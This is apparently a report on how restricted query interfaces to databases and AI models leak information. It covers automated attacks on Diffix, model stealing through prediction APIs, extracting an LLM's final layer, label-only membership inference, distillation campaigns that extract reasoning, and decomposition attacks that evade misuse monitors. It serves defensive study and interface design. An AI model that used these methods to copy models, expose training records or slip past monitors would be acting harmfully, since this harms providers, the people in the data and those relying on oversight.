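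QuerySnout keeps 100 competing sets of queries and improves them over 200 generations. QueryCheetah, which Stevanoski and colleagues developed from the same idea, keeps only one set. At each step it drops the query that contributes least to the prediction and tries a random replacement. QueryCheetah needs about 25 times as many steps as QuerySnout, but each step is 450 times faster, so the search takes about one-eighteenth of the time.

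The researchers started with a small part of Diffix's language, in which a query can require, exclude or ignore the secret and each of the five facts the attacker knows about the target. This allows 3⁶, or 729, queries and about 10^131 sets of 100 queries. The researchers then allowed ranges, lists and values other than the target's own, which raised the number of queries to about 1.3 billion and the number of sets to about 10^752. No search can cover more than a tiny fraction of either number of sets.

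They tested the attacks on three datasets. Two came from US population surveys, and the secret was a person's income bracket. The third came from an insurance company, and the secret was whether a person was interested in a policy. The table shows how often each attack found the secret.

| Attack | Adult (1994 census) | Census (population survey) | Insurance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First attack by Gadotti and colleagues | 76.3% | 76.9% | 73.0% |
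| QuerySnout, small language | 77.8% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| QueryCheetah, small language | 80.3% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| QueryCheetah, larger language | 80.9% | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| QueryCheetah, small language, with later defences | 74.7% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| QueryCheetah, larger language, with later defences | 75.8% | 75.9% | 84.1% |

Automated search beat the experts' first attack, but Stevanoski and colleagues left the experts' stronger second attack out of the comparison because it requires a person to think of conditions that exclude nobody. The table therefore doesn't show that software finds better attacks than people do.

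The larger language made little difference. It raised the attack's accuracy by less than one percentage point on the two population datasets, which is within the variation between runs, and by 2.6 points on the insurance data, where nearly every column was numerical and the attack could use ranges. Most of the leak was already there with 729 queries. The attacks in the larger language also exploited much the same weakness, comparing a group that could include the target with one that couldn't, but they often used a range or a list.

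The defences that Aircloak added after Birch reduced the leak but did not stop it. They lowered the attacks' accuracy by about five percentage points on the population datasets and by only one point on the insurance data. The attacks also did better when the software searched for them with the defences already on. On the Adult data, using the larger query language, the attacks found earlier were right 72.2% of the time once the researchers turned on the defences, while those from a new search were right 75.8% of the time.

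### Elm

The developers gave a different reason for the last version. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) reports that Diffix had not become widely used, even though it was free for universities and charities. It was difficult to install, analysts struggled with the restrictions on queries, and the data protection officers who had to approve it struggled to understand its defences. The developers therefore removed most of the query language and several of the defences it had required.

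An analyst using Elm names some columns, but can't set conditions, and receives a table of how many people or rows have each combination of values. In the paper's example, the analyst asks for counts by year of birth and the first three characters of the postcode. The true counts are 31, 2, 62 and 4. Elm leaves out the groups of two and four and returns noisy counts of 35 and 60 for the other two.

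An attacker can no longer use arithmetic to assemble a group of people, or add a condition that excludes nobody. Operators can also restrict how Elm groups values for analysts they don't trust, for instance by allowing only set widths for ranges. Francis and colleagues ran every attack they knew of against Elm and concluded that operators could configure it to resist all but one. Operators could prevent that one by changing the unusual data the attack depends on. They also argue that Elm is easier to use than differential privacy and gives more useful results, though with weaker protection in rare cases.

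Stevanoski and colleagues agree that Elm blocks the known attacks on people's attributes, which all rely on conditions. But they say that forbidding conditions "drastically reduces the general-purpose utility of the system". That seems right for the analysts Diffix was originally meant for, who can no longer ask for a sum or an average or combine two tables, but a city that wants to publish how many residents of each age group live in each district loses very little.

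Analysts can still answer some of the lost queries indirectly. To count the women who aren't on ward 3, an analyst can ask for the number of women in the hospital and the number on each ward, then subtract the ward 3 count from the total. The result contains the noise from both answers, and the method fails if Elm leaves out ward 3 because it has too few women.

The evidence for Elm's safety, like the evidence for Aspen's, is that the developers knew of no successful attack. It is more convincing for Elm because there are far fewer queries to check and the developers could learn from several years of other people's attacks.

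### Testing an interface before release

A hospital could run an automated search for attacks on its own query form before any researcher uses it. It would create practice databases with a random diagnosis for one patient, connect the planned form to each, and use the software to search for permitted queries that reveal the diagnosis. QueryCheetah adds one query-language feature at a time, and the hospital could do the same to see how much information each feature leaks. If ranges make attacks much more accurate and few researchers need them, the hospital can leave them out.

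It should repeat the search after every fix, because rerunning old attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. It should also test many patients, because Stevanoski and colleagues found that accuracy differed by tens of percentage points between people in the same dataset. A test on a few typical patients could miss the ones most at risk.

A search that finds nothing doesn't show the form is safe. Even the larger language in QueryCheetah left out arithmetic, and each attack could use only 100 queries. Cohen and Nissim's attack relied on arithmetic and, in their simulations, needed more than 1,000 queries to reach 95% accuracy. This search would therefore have missed the most accurate attack on Diffix. Birch's developers missed it too, although they had tested for reconstruction, because they assumed attackers would need many conditions to select a group. Outsiders are more likely to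 question such assumptions, and Aircloak made this easier by giving them the design documents and complete copies of the test data.

The same method can test an AI service if the tester can generate permitted queries automatically and plant a secret with a known answer. An assistant that turns English questions into database counts is a good candidate, because the tester can search over the database queries directly. If the interface has a free-text slot, random text would almost never form a useful attack, so another model would probably have to write the queries. The score also can't measure whether a service helps users cause harm, because there is no planted yes-or-no fact to recover.

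The number of answers needed is another obstacle. In Stevanoski and colleagues' experiments, each search in the small language took 5,000 steps and used 4,000 practice databases. Testing one new query per step on every database takes 20 million answers for a single target. A database can produce these quickly, but a language model that took one second per answer would need more than seven months if it answered one query at a time.

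## Copying or probing the model through its interface

A user who can't recover the records behind an interface may still be able to copy the model that answers the queries. Someone who copied OpenAI's moderation endpoint could test a million wordings of a threat on their own computer, with no query cap or audit log. Shevlane's scheme therefore pairs controls on use with controls on reproduction. Copies of more capable models are a bigger worry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that replicating a frontier model's core abilities without its safety measures increases the risk of misuse.

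### Three answers reveal a small model

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues studied online services that let customers train a model and then query it. Services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned a label and a precise confidence value, which was often enough to work out the model's parameters.

Suppose a spam filter takes two numbers, the links and exclamation marks per 100 words of a message, and returns the probability that the message is spam. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant to get the sum s, and computes the probability as 1/(1 + e^−s). A user who doesn't know the weights or the constant sends three queries.

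| Links | Exclamation marks | Probability of spam | Sum (s) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 26.9% | −1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 |

The filter returns only the probability p, but the user can calculate the sum as ln(p/(1 − p)). The first row gives the constant, −2. One link raises the sum by 1 and one exclamation mark by 0.5, so those are the weights. The user now knows the filter's whole formula and can predict, without another query, that a message with one of each will score 38%.

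Each score gives an equation in the model's weights, just as each total from the salary database gave an equation in the salaries. A model of this type with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are usually enough to find them. Tramèr and colleagues copied two models that they had trained themselves on Amazon's service. Copying one that recognised digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another trained on census data took 1,485 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

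Some of BigML's models were decision trees, which sort each input by a series of questions and don't produce equations like these. But the confidence values helped the researchers recognise which branch an input had reached. By changing the inputs and watching for a new value, they mapped one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013. Most of the services also accepted queries with some fields left blank, which made some attacks much easier. A fixed form can block such queries by making every field compulsory.

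Returning only the label is a partial defence, because a user can still find the border between spam and other mail. If the spam filter returns "spam" whenever the sum is above zero, the label changes at two links when there are no exclamation marks, and at four exclamation marks when there are no links. The user can find each of these points by repeatedly halving a range. Ten queries narrow a range of 0 to 10 to about 0.01, so about 20 queries locate both points and therefore the border. They don't reveal the probabilities, since doubling both weights and the constant would leave every label the same, but a spammer can evade the filter by knowing only the border.

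Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks on more complex models produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as the attacks that used confidence values. A low query cap could therefore be worthwhile, provided the attacker can't open more accounts.

### The last layer of a language model

Large language models have too many parameters, combined in too complicated a way, for anyone to solve for them like this. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that the last step of the calculation is simple enough to reveal some information about the model.

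Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores can't vary independently.

For example, suppose a model has a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. Two prompts produce the scores (2, 1, 5, 5) and (1, 3, 5, 10), and a third produces (3, 4, 10, 15), which is the sum of the first two. Every later list will also be a weighted sum of the first two. The rank, which is the number of lists that aren't weighted sums of earlier ones, therefore stops growing at two, and the user learns the hidden width.

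If W is the last layer's matrix and the columns of H are the model's internal lists for a set of prompts, the scores are Q = WH. The rank of Q can't exceed the hidden width, and with enough varied prompts the two are normally equal. Because computers round numbers, the researchers estimated the rank by looking for a sharp drop in the size of the independent patterns in the scores. On an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, they needed slightly more than 2,048 full lists of scores. They came within one of the correct width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

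The same lists also reveal the last layer itself, except for an unknown square matrix that mixes its columns.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full lists, but OpenAI let developers see the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining these two features over many queries, the researchers could rebuild the full lists. They tested five of OpenAI's models with its permission, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width of each one.

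| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To keep the weights secure, the researchers didn't copy the last layers of the bottom three models. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

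The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it has about 131 million of the roughly seven billion parameters, or less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical harm from learning this one. But they showed that, for as little as a dollar, an attacker can use two convenient features to learn something a provider has chosen to keep secret.

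OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested forbidding requests that use both features, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the probabilities alone doesn't stop it, because a user can still find out how far to raise a token's score before the model chooses it, much like finding the border of the spam filter. Without the probabilities, the researchers' best attack needed 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query. Replacing the adjustable scores with a list of banned tokens would stop the attack, but developers who adjust scores to steer the model's writing would lose a useful tool.

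A fixed form that returns only a few scores also prevents this attack. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns 13 scores, so a matrix of its outputs has rank at most 13, too low to reveal a width in the thousands. Someone could still train a copy of the model on those scores.

### What a bare label reveals about the training data

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. Membership inference uses such differences to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can itself be private information. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns that the neighbour has had cancer.

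Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, tested whether hiding a model's confidence scores prevents attackers from working out which records it was trained on. The attacker changes a record slightly, for example by adding random noise to a photograph, and checks whether the model's label changes. Records from the training data usually keep their label under larger changes, so the attacker can use the amount of change needed in place of the hidden score.

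The table compares the label-only attacks with one that used full scores and with a simple test, which assumes that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. Half of the records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Simple test | Full scores | Labels only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
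| Hospital stays (Texas) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Places visited (Location) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records (Adult) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Removing the scores therefore reduced the attack's success by at most four percentage points, but it made the attack much slower. An attacker with full scores can make a guess from a single query, while the label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to do as well on a similar set of photographs. At one commercial service's prices, those queries cost about 25 cents. The tests on the other four datasets used 10,000 queries. Even with fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks beat the simple test by four points.

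These results overstate the danger to someone in a large training set. The models were trained on 1,000 to 30,000 records and had memorised many of them, and the attacks became less accurate as the training sets grew. Accuracy measured on an even mix of training records and other records is also misleading when few of the people checked are in the training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found nearly all the training records, so an accuracy of 88% means they wrongly flagged about 24% of the others. If an attacker checked 1,000 people of whom only ten were in the training data, an attack like this would flag about 248, about 238 of them wrongly. *OSLO* (2024), a later membership-inference study, likewise notes that earlier label-only attacks had difficulty finding many training records while keeping false alarms rare.

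Still, a designer can't protect training data just by hiding or blurring the scores. A defence called MemGuard, which alters the scores but not the labels, reduced the accuracy of the full-score attack on the hospital data from 84.0% to 50%. The label-only attack was still right 80.3% of the time. Restricting the input to menus might not help much either, because the researchers ran the attack on yes-or-no data by flipping some of the values at random.

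Differential privacy carries over from databases here because the aim is to protect one person's record. The developer has to apply it during training, by limiting each record's influence and adding noise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that this and a strong penalty on large weights both worked, but made the model less accurate. To keep accuracy close to that of an unprotected model, they had to set ε above 100, where the formal guarantee is very weak. The best compromise was to train the model on public data first, then on the private data with differential privacy.

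### Copying by training on answers

A company can gain another model's abilities without access to its parameters by training its own model on a large number of the other model's answers. This is called distillation. AI developers often use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Since 2025, American developers have increasingly accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission.

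Of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges targeted coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

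These campaigns used about 24,000 accounts and averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a cap on each account would have to be very low to prevent them. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign against OpenAI that was spread even more thinly. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts, or about four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no evidence.

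In September the US government made similar accusations. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six companies and says that they have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. That could make a copy worse, but an honest customer mistaken for a copier would also get worse answers and might never find out.

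The attackers in the campaign against OpenAI wanted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes as the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI shows users only a summary of it. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports an experiment in which OpenAI tested how much difference showing only the summary makes. OpenAI had a strong model do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of a weaker model on the results, one with the summaries and the other with the full reasoning. It then gave both copies some further training that rewarded correct answers.

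In the setting that let the models reason longest, the model trained on summaries scored 26.2% and 30.6% on two tests of cybersecurity skill, and the one trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% and 38.4%. With much less reasoning allowed, the order reversed on one of the tests, with 18.0% for summaries and 13.6% for full reasoning. Showing a summary instead of the full reasoning therefore seems to make a copy weaker at long tasks, but the effect isn't consistent.

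OpenAI has also made its interface stricter while keeping it as open chat. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 日本時事新聞, the newer model discards later reasoning if a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation. Honest developers who shorten old messages to save money may therefore have to pay for the model to redo its reasoning, wait longer and get worse answers.

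### What a fixed form would have changed

A fixed form would have prevented most of this copying, because it would not have returned the behaviour the companies wanted. If Anthropic's models had returned only one of 16 labels, 16 million answers would have carried at most 64 million bits, or eight megabytes. More importantly, a model can't be trained to write software or use tools by imitating severity labels. But Anthropic's customers also pay for code and tool use, and a fixed form would have withheld these from them too.

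A scoring service that accepts free text can still help train another model in abilities much broader than scoring. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that it could use the grades, a typical fixed-form answer, as rewards when training its own model. A company could train a model to write patches in the same way, by submitting the model's attempts to a service that returns only a score for each one and rewarding the attempts that score well. This takes a lot of queries, and the model being trained must already produce some reasonable attempts, since the scores can only show which of its own attempts are better.

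The narrow model behind a fixed form is also fairly easy to copy. A customer of the software triage service could save the severity labels for 20,000 old bug reports and train a classifier on them. The copy would only rate flaws, making it far less dangerous than a copy of a general model, but its owner could rate any number of flaws without the company noticing.

The harm from copying the model depends on what else the copier could use. If public records of old flaws are good enough to train a similar classifier, the company loses some business but an attacker gains little. If the labels depend on private reports, or if the service only works while its rules are secret, as with a spam filter, a copy could do real damage. In those cases the company should restrict who can send thousands of queries, even though each answer is only a label.

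## When harmless answers add up to harmful help

Some users want help with something harmful, rather than private records or a copy of the model. They may be able to get it by combining answers that are each harmless. Suppose the software triage service labels a flaw "critical" and recommends checking the length of an input. The maintainer needs both to fix the flaw. An attacker who can read the program's public code can use the same information to choose a flaw and work out where it is. The company could review each answer and find nothing wrong with it.

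Such answers are dual-use, so a check that judges each answer separately must either allow them or refuse the maintainer too. Experiments have confirmed that people can combine harmless-looking answers from AI models into help that the same models refuse to give directly.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) explain why a better filter wouldn't solve this. A filter that checks one answer has no access to the other pieces, which the user may have requested in separate conversations, or to the user's plan for combining them. Combining pieces is dangerous when they contain something the user doesn't know and the user can work out how they fit together. A service that returned single letters would give out every piece of every dangerous text, but it would help nobody, because users would have to know the text already to arrange the letters.

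### Why a strict output form is not enough

The same paper considers a model that may return only two strings, such as "yes" and "no". If users can write anything and the model follows their instructions reliably, they can in principle extract almost any forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 500 characters would take about 4,000 answers. A classifier that can only rate flaws can't leak text this way, because it doesn't follow instructions.

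If the designer also restricts the input to a menu, the provider could in theory check every combination of answers before launch. Glukhov and colleagues think this could require unreasonable resources. For example, a menu with 1,000 possible queries has 499,500 pairs of answers, which another model could probably review, but it has about 166 million sets of three and more than 10^41 sets of twenty.

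### Measuring what a user learns

A year later, several of the same researchers proposed a way to measure the problem. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, stop asking whether each answer is permitted and ask how much closer the answers bring a user to forbidden knowledge. They call their measure impermissible information leakage (IIL):

IIL = p(a\* | h, q) × ln [ p(a\* | h, q) / p(a\* | q) ].

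Here q is a forbidden question, a\* is its correct answer, and h is the history of the user's queries and the service's answers. The user's confidence in the correct answer is p(a\* | q) before using the service and p(a\* | h, q) afterwards. The table gives examples, using natural logarithms.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 25% | 80% | 0.93 |
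| 80% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Confidence rises ninefold in both of the last two rows, but only the first of these users ends up with an answer worth acting on, so the formula multiplies the logarithm by the final confidence. The third row shows that the measure counts only what the service adds, so a user who already knew most of the answer gains little. If a question has several forbidden answers, the formula adds up the leakage for each. It leaves out growing confidence in a wrong answer, since that doesn't bring an attacker any closer.

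Glukhov and colleagues estimate these probabilities by using a second language model in place of the user and multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous knowledge. This makes the leakage easy to calculate, but picking the right answer is very different from being able to carry out a harmful task. The formula also gives the same score to a fact that could help someone kill thousands of people as to one that could help someone cheat on their taxes.

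### A limit for a series of answers

Suppose that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the query and whoever the user. (This ε limits leakage and isn't the ε of differential privacy.) Glukhov and colleagues prove that for k queries, chosen without seeing the earlier answers,

total leakage ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ.

The first term adds up the leakage from each answer alone. Each D measures how strongly an answer depends on the earlier ones, for someone who already knows the answer to the forbidden question.

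The D terms matter because two answers can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose the forbidden question is whether two people work in the same building, and each is equally likely to work in the north or the south building. Learning where only one of them works leaves the user's confidence at 50%, so each answer alone leaks zero. Learning both answers settles the question, which is a leakage of ln 2, or about 0.69. In the formula, kε is zero and D₂ is about 0.69.

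Glukhov and colleagues note that the D terms are zero if the forbidden answer determines every reply, or if the replies are independent once that answer is known. The D terms can be nonzero even if the model always gives the same reply to the same query. In the example, the service always gives the same location for each person, and D₂ is still 0.69. Setting the D terms to zero simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out the most worrying combinations, whose pieces are useless until someone puts them together.

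### What a fixed form buys in theory

One way to keep within the limit is to answer only part of the time. The service gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. If the worst single answer would leak L, the service can set

t = min(ε / L, 1).

Suppose a provider wants to limit total leakage to 0.1 over 20 queries. That much leakage would raise someone's confidence from 25% to about 34%. If the D terms are zero, each query may leak 0.1/20, or 0.005. The table uses invented values of L to show how many queries the provider may answer with different interfaces.

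| Interface | Worst answer leaks (L) | Share answered (t) | Answers expected from 20 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open chat | 0.5 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Fixed form | 0.01 | 50% | 10 |
| Narrower fixed form | 0.005 | 100% | 20 |

The first fixed form allows fifty times as many answers as open chat under the same limit. If empty replies are worth nothing, each service keeps only the share t of its value to honest users. With open chat, 82% of people who sent 20 queries would get no answer to any of them.

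A short answer doesn't guarantee a low L. A single "yes" can raise a user's confidence in a forbidden answer from 50% to 100%. That is a leakage of 0.69, higher than for the worst open-chat answer in the table. The fixed form's lower figure has to come from leaving out the queries that leak most.

A menu also lets the provider estimate how much information each option leaks, answer the harmless ones every time, and withhold answers only for the others. An empty reply then reveals nothing about the answer, as with a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse a query without using its answer. In open chat, the provider would first have to recognise which queries were sensitive.

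Low leakage per answer also slows attackers when the service answers every query. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which uses a related measure, finds that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the leakage per query. By that rule, an attack would need about fifty times as many queries if the leakage fell from 0.5 to 0.01.

A limit on average leakage still allows rare, large leaks. In the open-chat example, someone who sends the most dangerous query 20 times has an 18% chance of receiving the full answer at least once. If a thousand people tried this, about 180 would succeed, and the service would remain within its limit.

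### The worst case depends on what people already know

To set t, the provider has to know L, the worst case over every permitted query and everything a user might already know. An answer that is useless to most people may be the last fact someone else needs. For example, if a user knows that a radio presenter is two inches shorter than the average woman in some country, publishing that average reveals the presenter's height. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) discusses a proof by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor that no useful release of data can prevent every such inference if there is no limit on what users might already know.

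A provider that allowed for every possible user would therefore have to assume a high L for almost any useful answer, which would push t toward zero. Glukhov and colleagues let the provider specify which users to consider, but the guarantee then depends on how well the provider chooses. The provider also needs a list of forbidden questions, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the full set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance.

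A leakage limit is more workable when the secret is a particular text. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that keeps a ledger for each private document. As the model writes an answer, the system measures how far the probabilities for each token move from a baseline, and it prevents further movement once the answer has used up its budget. Budgets add up across answers about the same document. A budget that sounds strict can still allow a lot of leakage. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 units of information on the paper's scale, yet a budget of 4 guarantees only that a user's chance of guessing the code is at most 34%. To do the same for dangerous knowledge, a provider would need a suitable baseline, such as a model without that knowledge, and it could then offer that model to the public instead.

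The triage company could still estimate leakage by writing a few hundred questions it doesn't want to help anyone answer, using several models with different knowledge in place of users, and recording the largest leakage it finds. The true worst case may be higher. If the company measures 0.01 and the true figure is 0.1, answering half of all queries could leak 1.0 over 20 queries, ten times the intended limit. The test is more useful for comparing two versions of a form. If adding a field for suggested fixes triples the largest leakage found, the company has a good reason to leave the field out or restrict who sees it.

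### Separate accounts

The limit also requires the provider to count each person's queries across all their accounts. Someone with 50 accounts can send 1,000 queries instead of 20, which raises the total leakage allowed from 0.1 to 5. To keep the total at 0.1, the provider would have to lower the limit for each answer to 0.0001, and the first fixed form in the table could then answer only 1% of queries.

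Recent defences try to recognise a harmful series of queries without calculating leakage. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries and has a model judge them together. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the larger of the two models tested scored 0.86 when it judged queries together and 0.71 when it judged them one at a time. The defence raised more false alarms when harmful users also sent many innocent queries, and it only works if each person keeps the same account.

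TwinGate links requests by their content, without using accounts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TwinGate* that the system detected more than 76% of harmful aims it hadn't seen in training and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That is a good result for a system with no information about who is asking. However, on a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a 0.2% error rate would mean 20,000 wrongly flagged requests daily.

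A later paper with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reaches a much less hopeful conclusion. In its example, three accounts each request one part of a program. The accounts might belong to one attacker or to three strangers who each need only their own part. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, no monitor can tell the two cases apart, however well it interprets the requests.

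The researchers then calculate how many honest requests a monitor must block to stop such attacks. Suppose that for every attacker, at least ten honest users request each part, that nothing in the records distinguishes those users from the attacker, and that the attacker tries only once. A monitor that stops half of the attacks must block, on average, five honest requests for each attack. The monitor can do better if honest users return through known accounts while attackers use new ones, but this advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying and learn from each refusal.

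They also tested ten defences, including an adapted version of TwinGate. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same capabilities and 0.5% of unrelated requests, and none reliably stopped the attacks within those limits. TwinGate probably looked better in its own tests because most of the harmless requests there had little to do with the harmful ones.

This result matters for fixed forms because the proof assumes the monitor has perfect information about what each request contributes to a harmful task. Menus can come close to providing that information, since every option has a known meaning, but the monitor still can't identify who will combine the answers. A form can stop the attack by leaving out one of the necessary parts, but then honest users can't get that part either.

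Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably, making new accounts costly, or controlling what happens to the answers. The triage company could try the last option by sending each patch privately to the project's registered maintainers, regardless of who reported the flaw. An attacker who opened a hundred accounts and requested a hundred patches would then receive none of them.

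### Honest users who need the same knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method of limiting leakage also limits what honest users can learn. If each answer may leak at most ε, then

U ≤ ε + min (H + P).

U is how much an answer tells an honest user about their own question. H is how uncertain that user would still be after learning the answer to a forbidden question, and P is how much the service's answer reveals about the permitted answers to that forbidden question. The minimum is over all forbidden questions and all the attackers the provider considers, so the forbidden question closest to what the honest user wants sets the limit.

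When a user asks about something unrelated, H is large and the theorem hardly limits what they can learn. But when a maintainer asks whether a flaw would let an outsider take over a server, H is zero, because an attacker wants to know the same thing. The maintainer can then learn almost nothing, even if "yes" is forbidden and "no" is permitted. If the service said "no" about harmless flaws and stayed silent about the rest, its silence would mean "yes", and the leakage would exceed the limit.

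The theorem applies to every interface that stays within the leakage limit, including fixed forms. At best, the designer can choose a form that puts the loss on questions few honest users ask. To give the maintainer more help than the attacker, the company has to treat them differently, for example through vetted access.

### The comparison with differential privacy

Glukhov and colleagues compare today's filters with early attempts to protect personal data by removing names. Those attempts failed because a combination of details could still identify someone. Differential privacy replaced them, and the researchers hope their framework will start a similar change in AI safety. They are right about why checking pieces one at a time fails, but differential privacy works partly because it doesn't try to hide general knowledge.

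*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that a certain man smokes can now infer that his risk is higher, even if the research took place before he was born. The paper argues that treating this as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to measures that compare what someone believes before and after a release, as the leakage formula does. Such a measure counts too much for privacy because it includes general knowledge, but that kind of knowledge is exactly what a provider wants to withhold to prevent misuse.

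The trade-off between safety and usefulness is much harsher for AI providers than for hospitals that add noise to their patient counts. The noise matters less as a hospital's number of patients grows, but a dangerous method doesn't become easier to hide as a provider collects more data. An answer too vague to help a poisoner is also too vague for a vaccine researcher who needs the same method.

Differential privacy also removes the need to search for a worst case. *Differential Privacy* (2011) proves that it limits leakage whatever users knew beforehand, and the limit covers every possible result, including rare ones that an average can hide. This works for the hospital because one patient can change a count by at most one. No such rule limits how much a single answer about software or chemistry can add to what a user can do.

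## Measuring what users lose

Glukhov and colleagues proved that limiting what attackers can learn also limits what some honest users can learn. A provider can't use their theorem to predict how many of its customers' tasks will fail, so it has to collect real tasks and try them to find out.

### Testing a form on real tasks

Suppose the software triage company wants to know how its planned form compares with open chat. It first collects 1,000 tasks that maintainers needed help with. The log of an existing form is a poor source, because people who couldn't find a suitable option will have given up or asked for something else. The company could instead give some maintainers open chat for a month, or ask them to note each time they want help. It should remove any task it would want every service to refuse, since honest users lose nothing when a service fails at those. It should keep dual-use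 tasks from honest maintainers.

The second step is to find the form's coverage, the share of users' real tasks that it can express. Someone who knows the form well tries to enter each of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. If they succeed with 600, the coverage is 60%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. A sample of 100 tasks would raise that margin to about ten points.

Maintainers then attempt the tasks with both services, and the company judges the results by the same standard, such as whether the maintainers fixed the right flaw. In this example, they complete 90% of the tasks the form covers when using the form, and 85% of all tasks when using chat, whether or not the form covers them.

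| Tasks | Number | Completed with the form | Completed with chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covered by the form | 600 | 540 | 510 |
| Not covered | 400 | 0 | 340 |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 850 |

Over all 1,000 tasks, the form completes 310 fewer than chat, but if the company tested only the covered tasks, it would conclude that the form was better. Making the form more accurate wouldn't close this gap, because even a perfect score on the covered tasks would mean completing only 600. At its present accuracy, the form would have to cover about 945 tasks to match chat.

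Some tasks also matter more than others. If the covered tasks are severity ratings that save five minutes each, and the rest are patches that save four hours each, the form saves maintainers 45 hours and chat saves about 1,400. The form then completes 64% as many tasks as chat but saves only 3% as much time.

The last step is to count the time that users lose on workarounds. Maintainers might try to fit 100 of the uncovered tasks into the form by splitting each report into several smaller ones. If this takes 20 extra minutes per task and works for 70 of them, the form's total rises to 610, but the maintainers have spent 33 more hours. That figure includes the time spent on the 30 failed attempts, which the company should also count.

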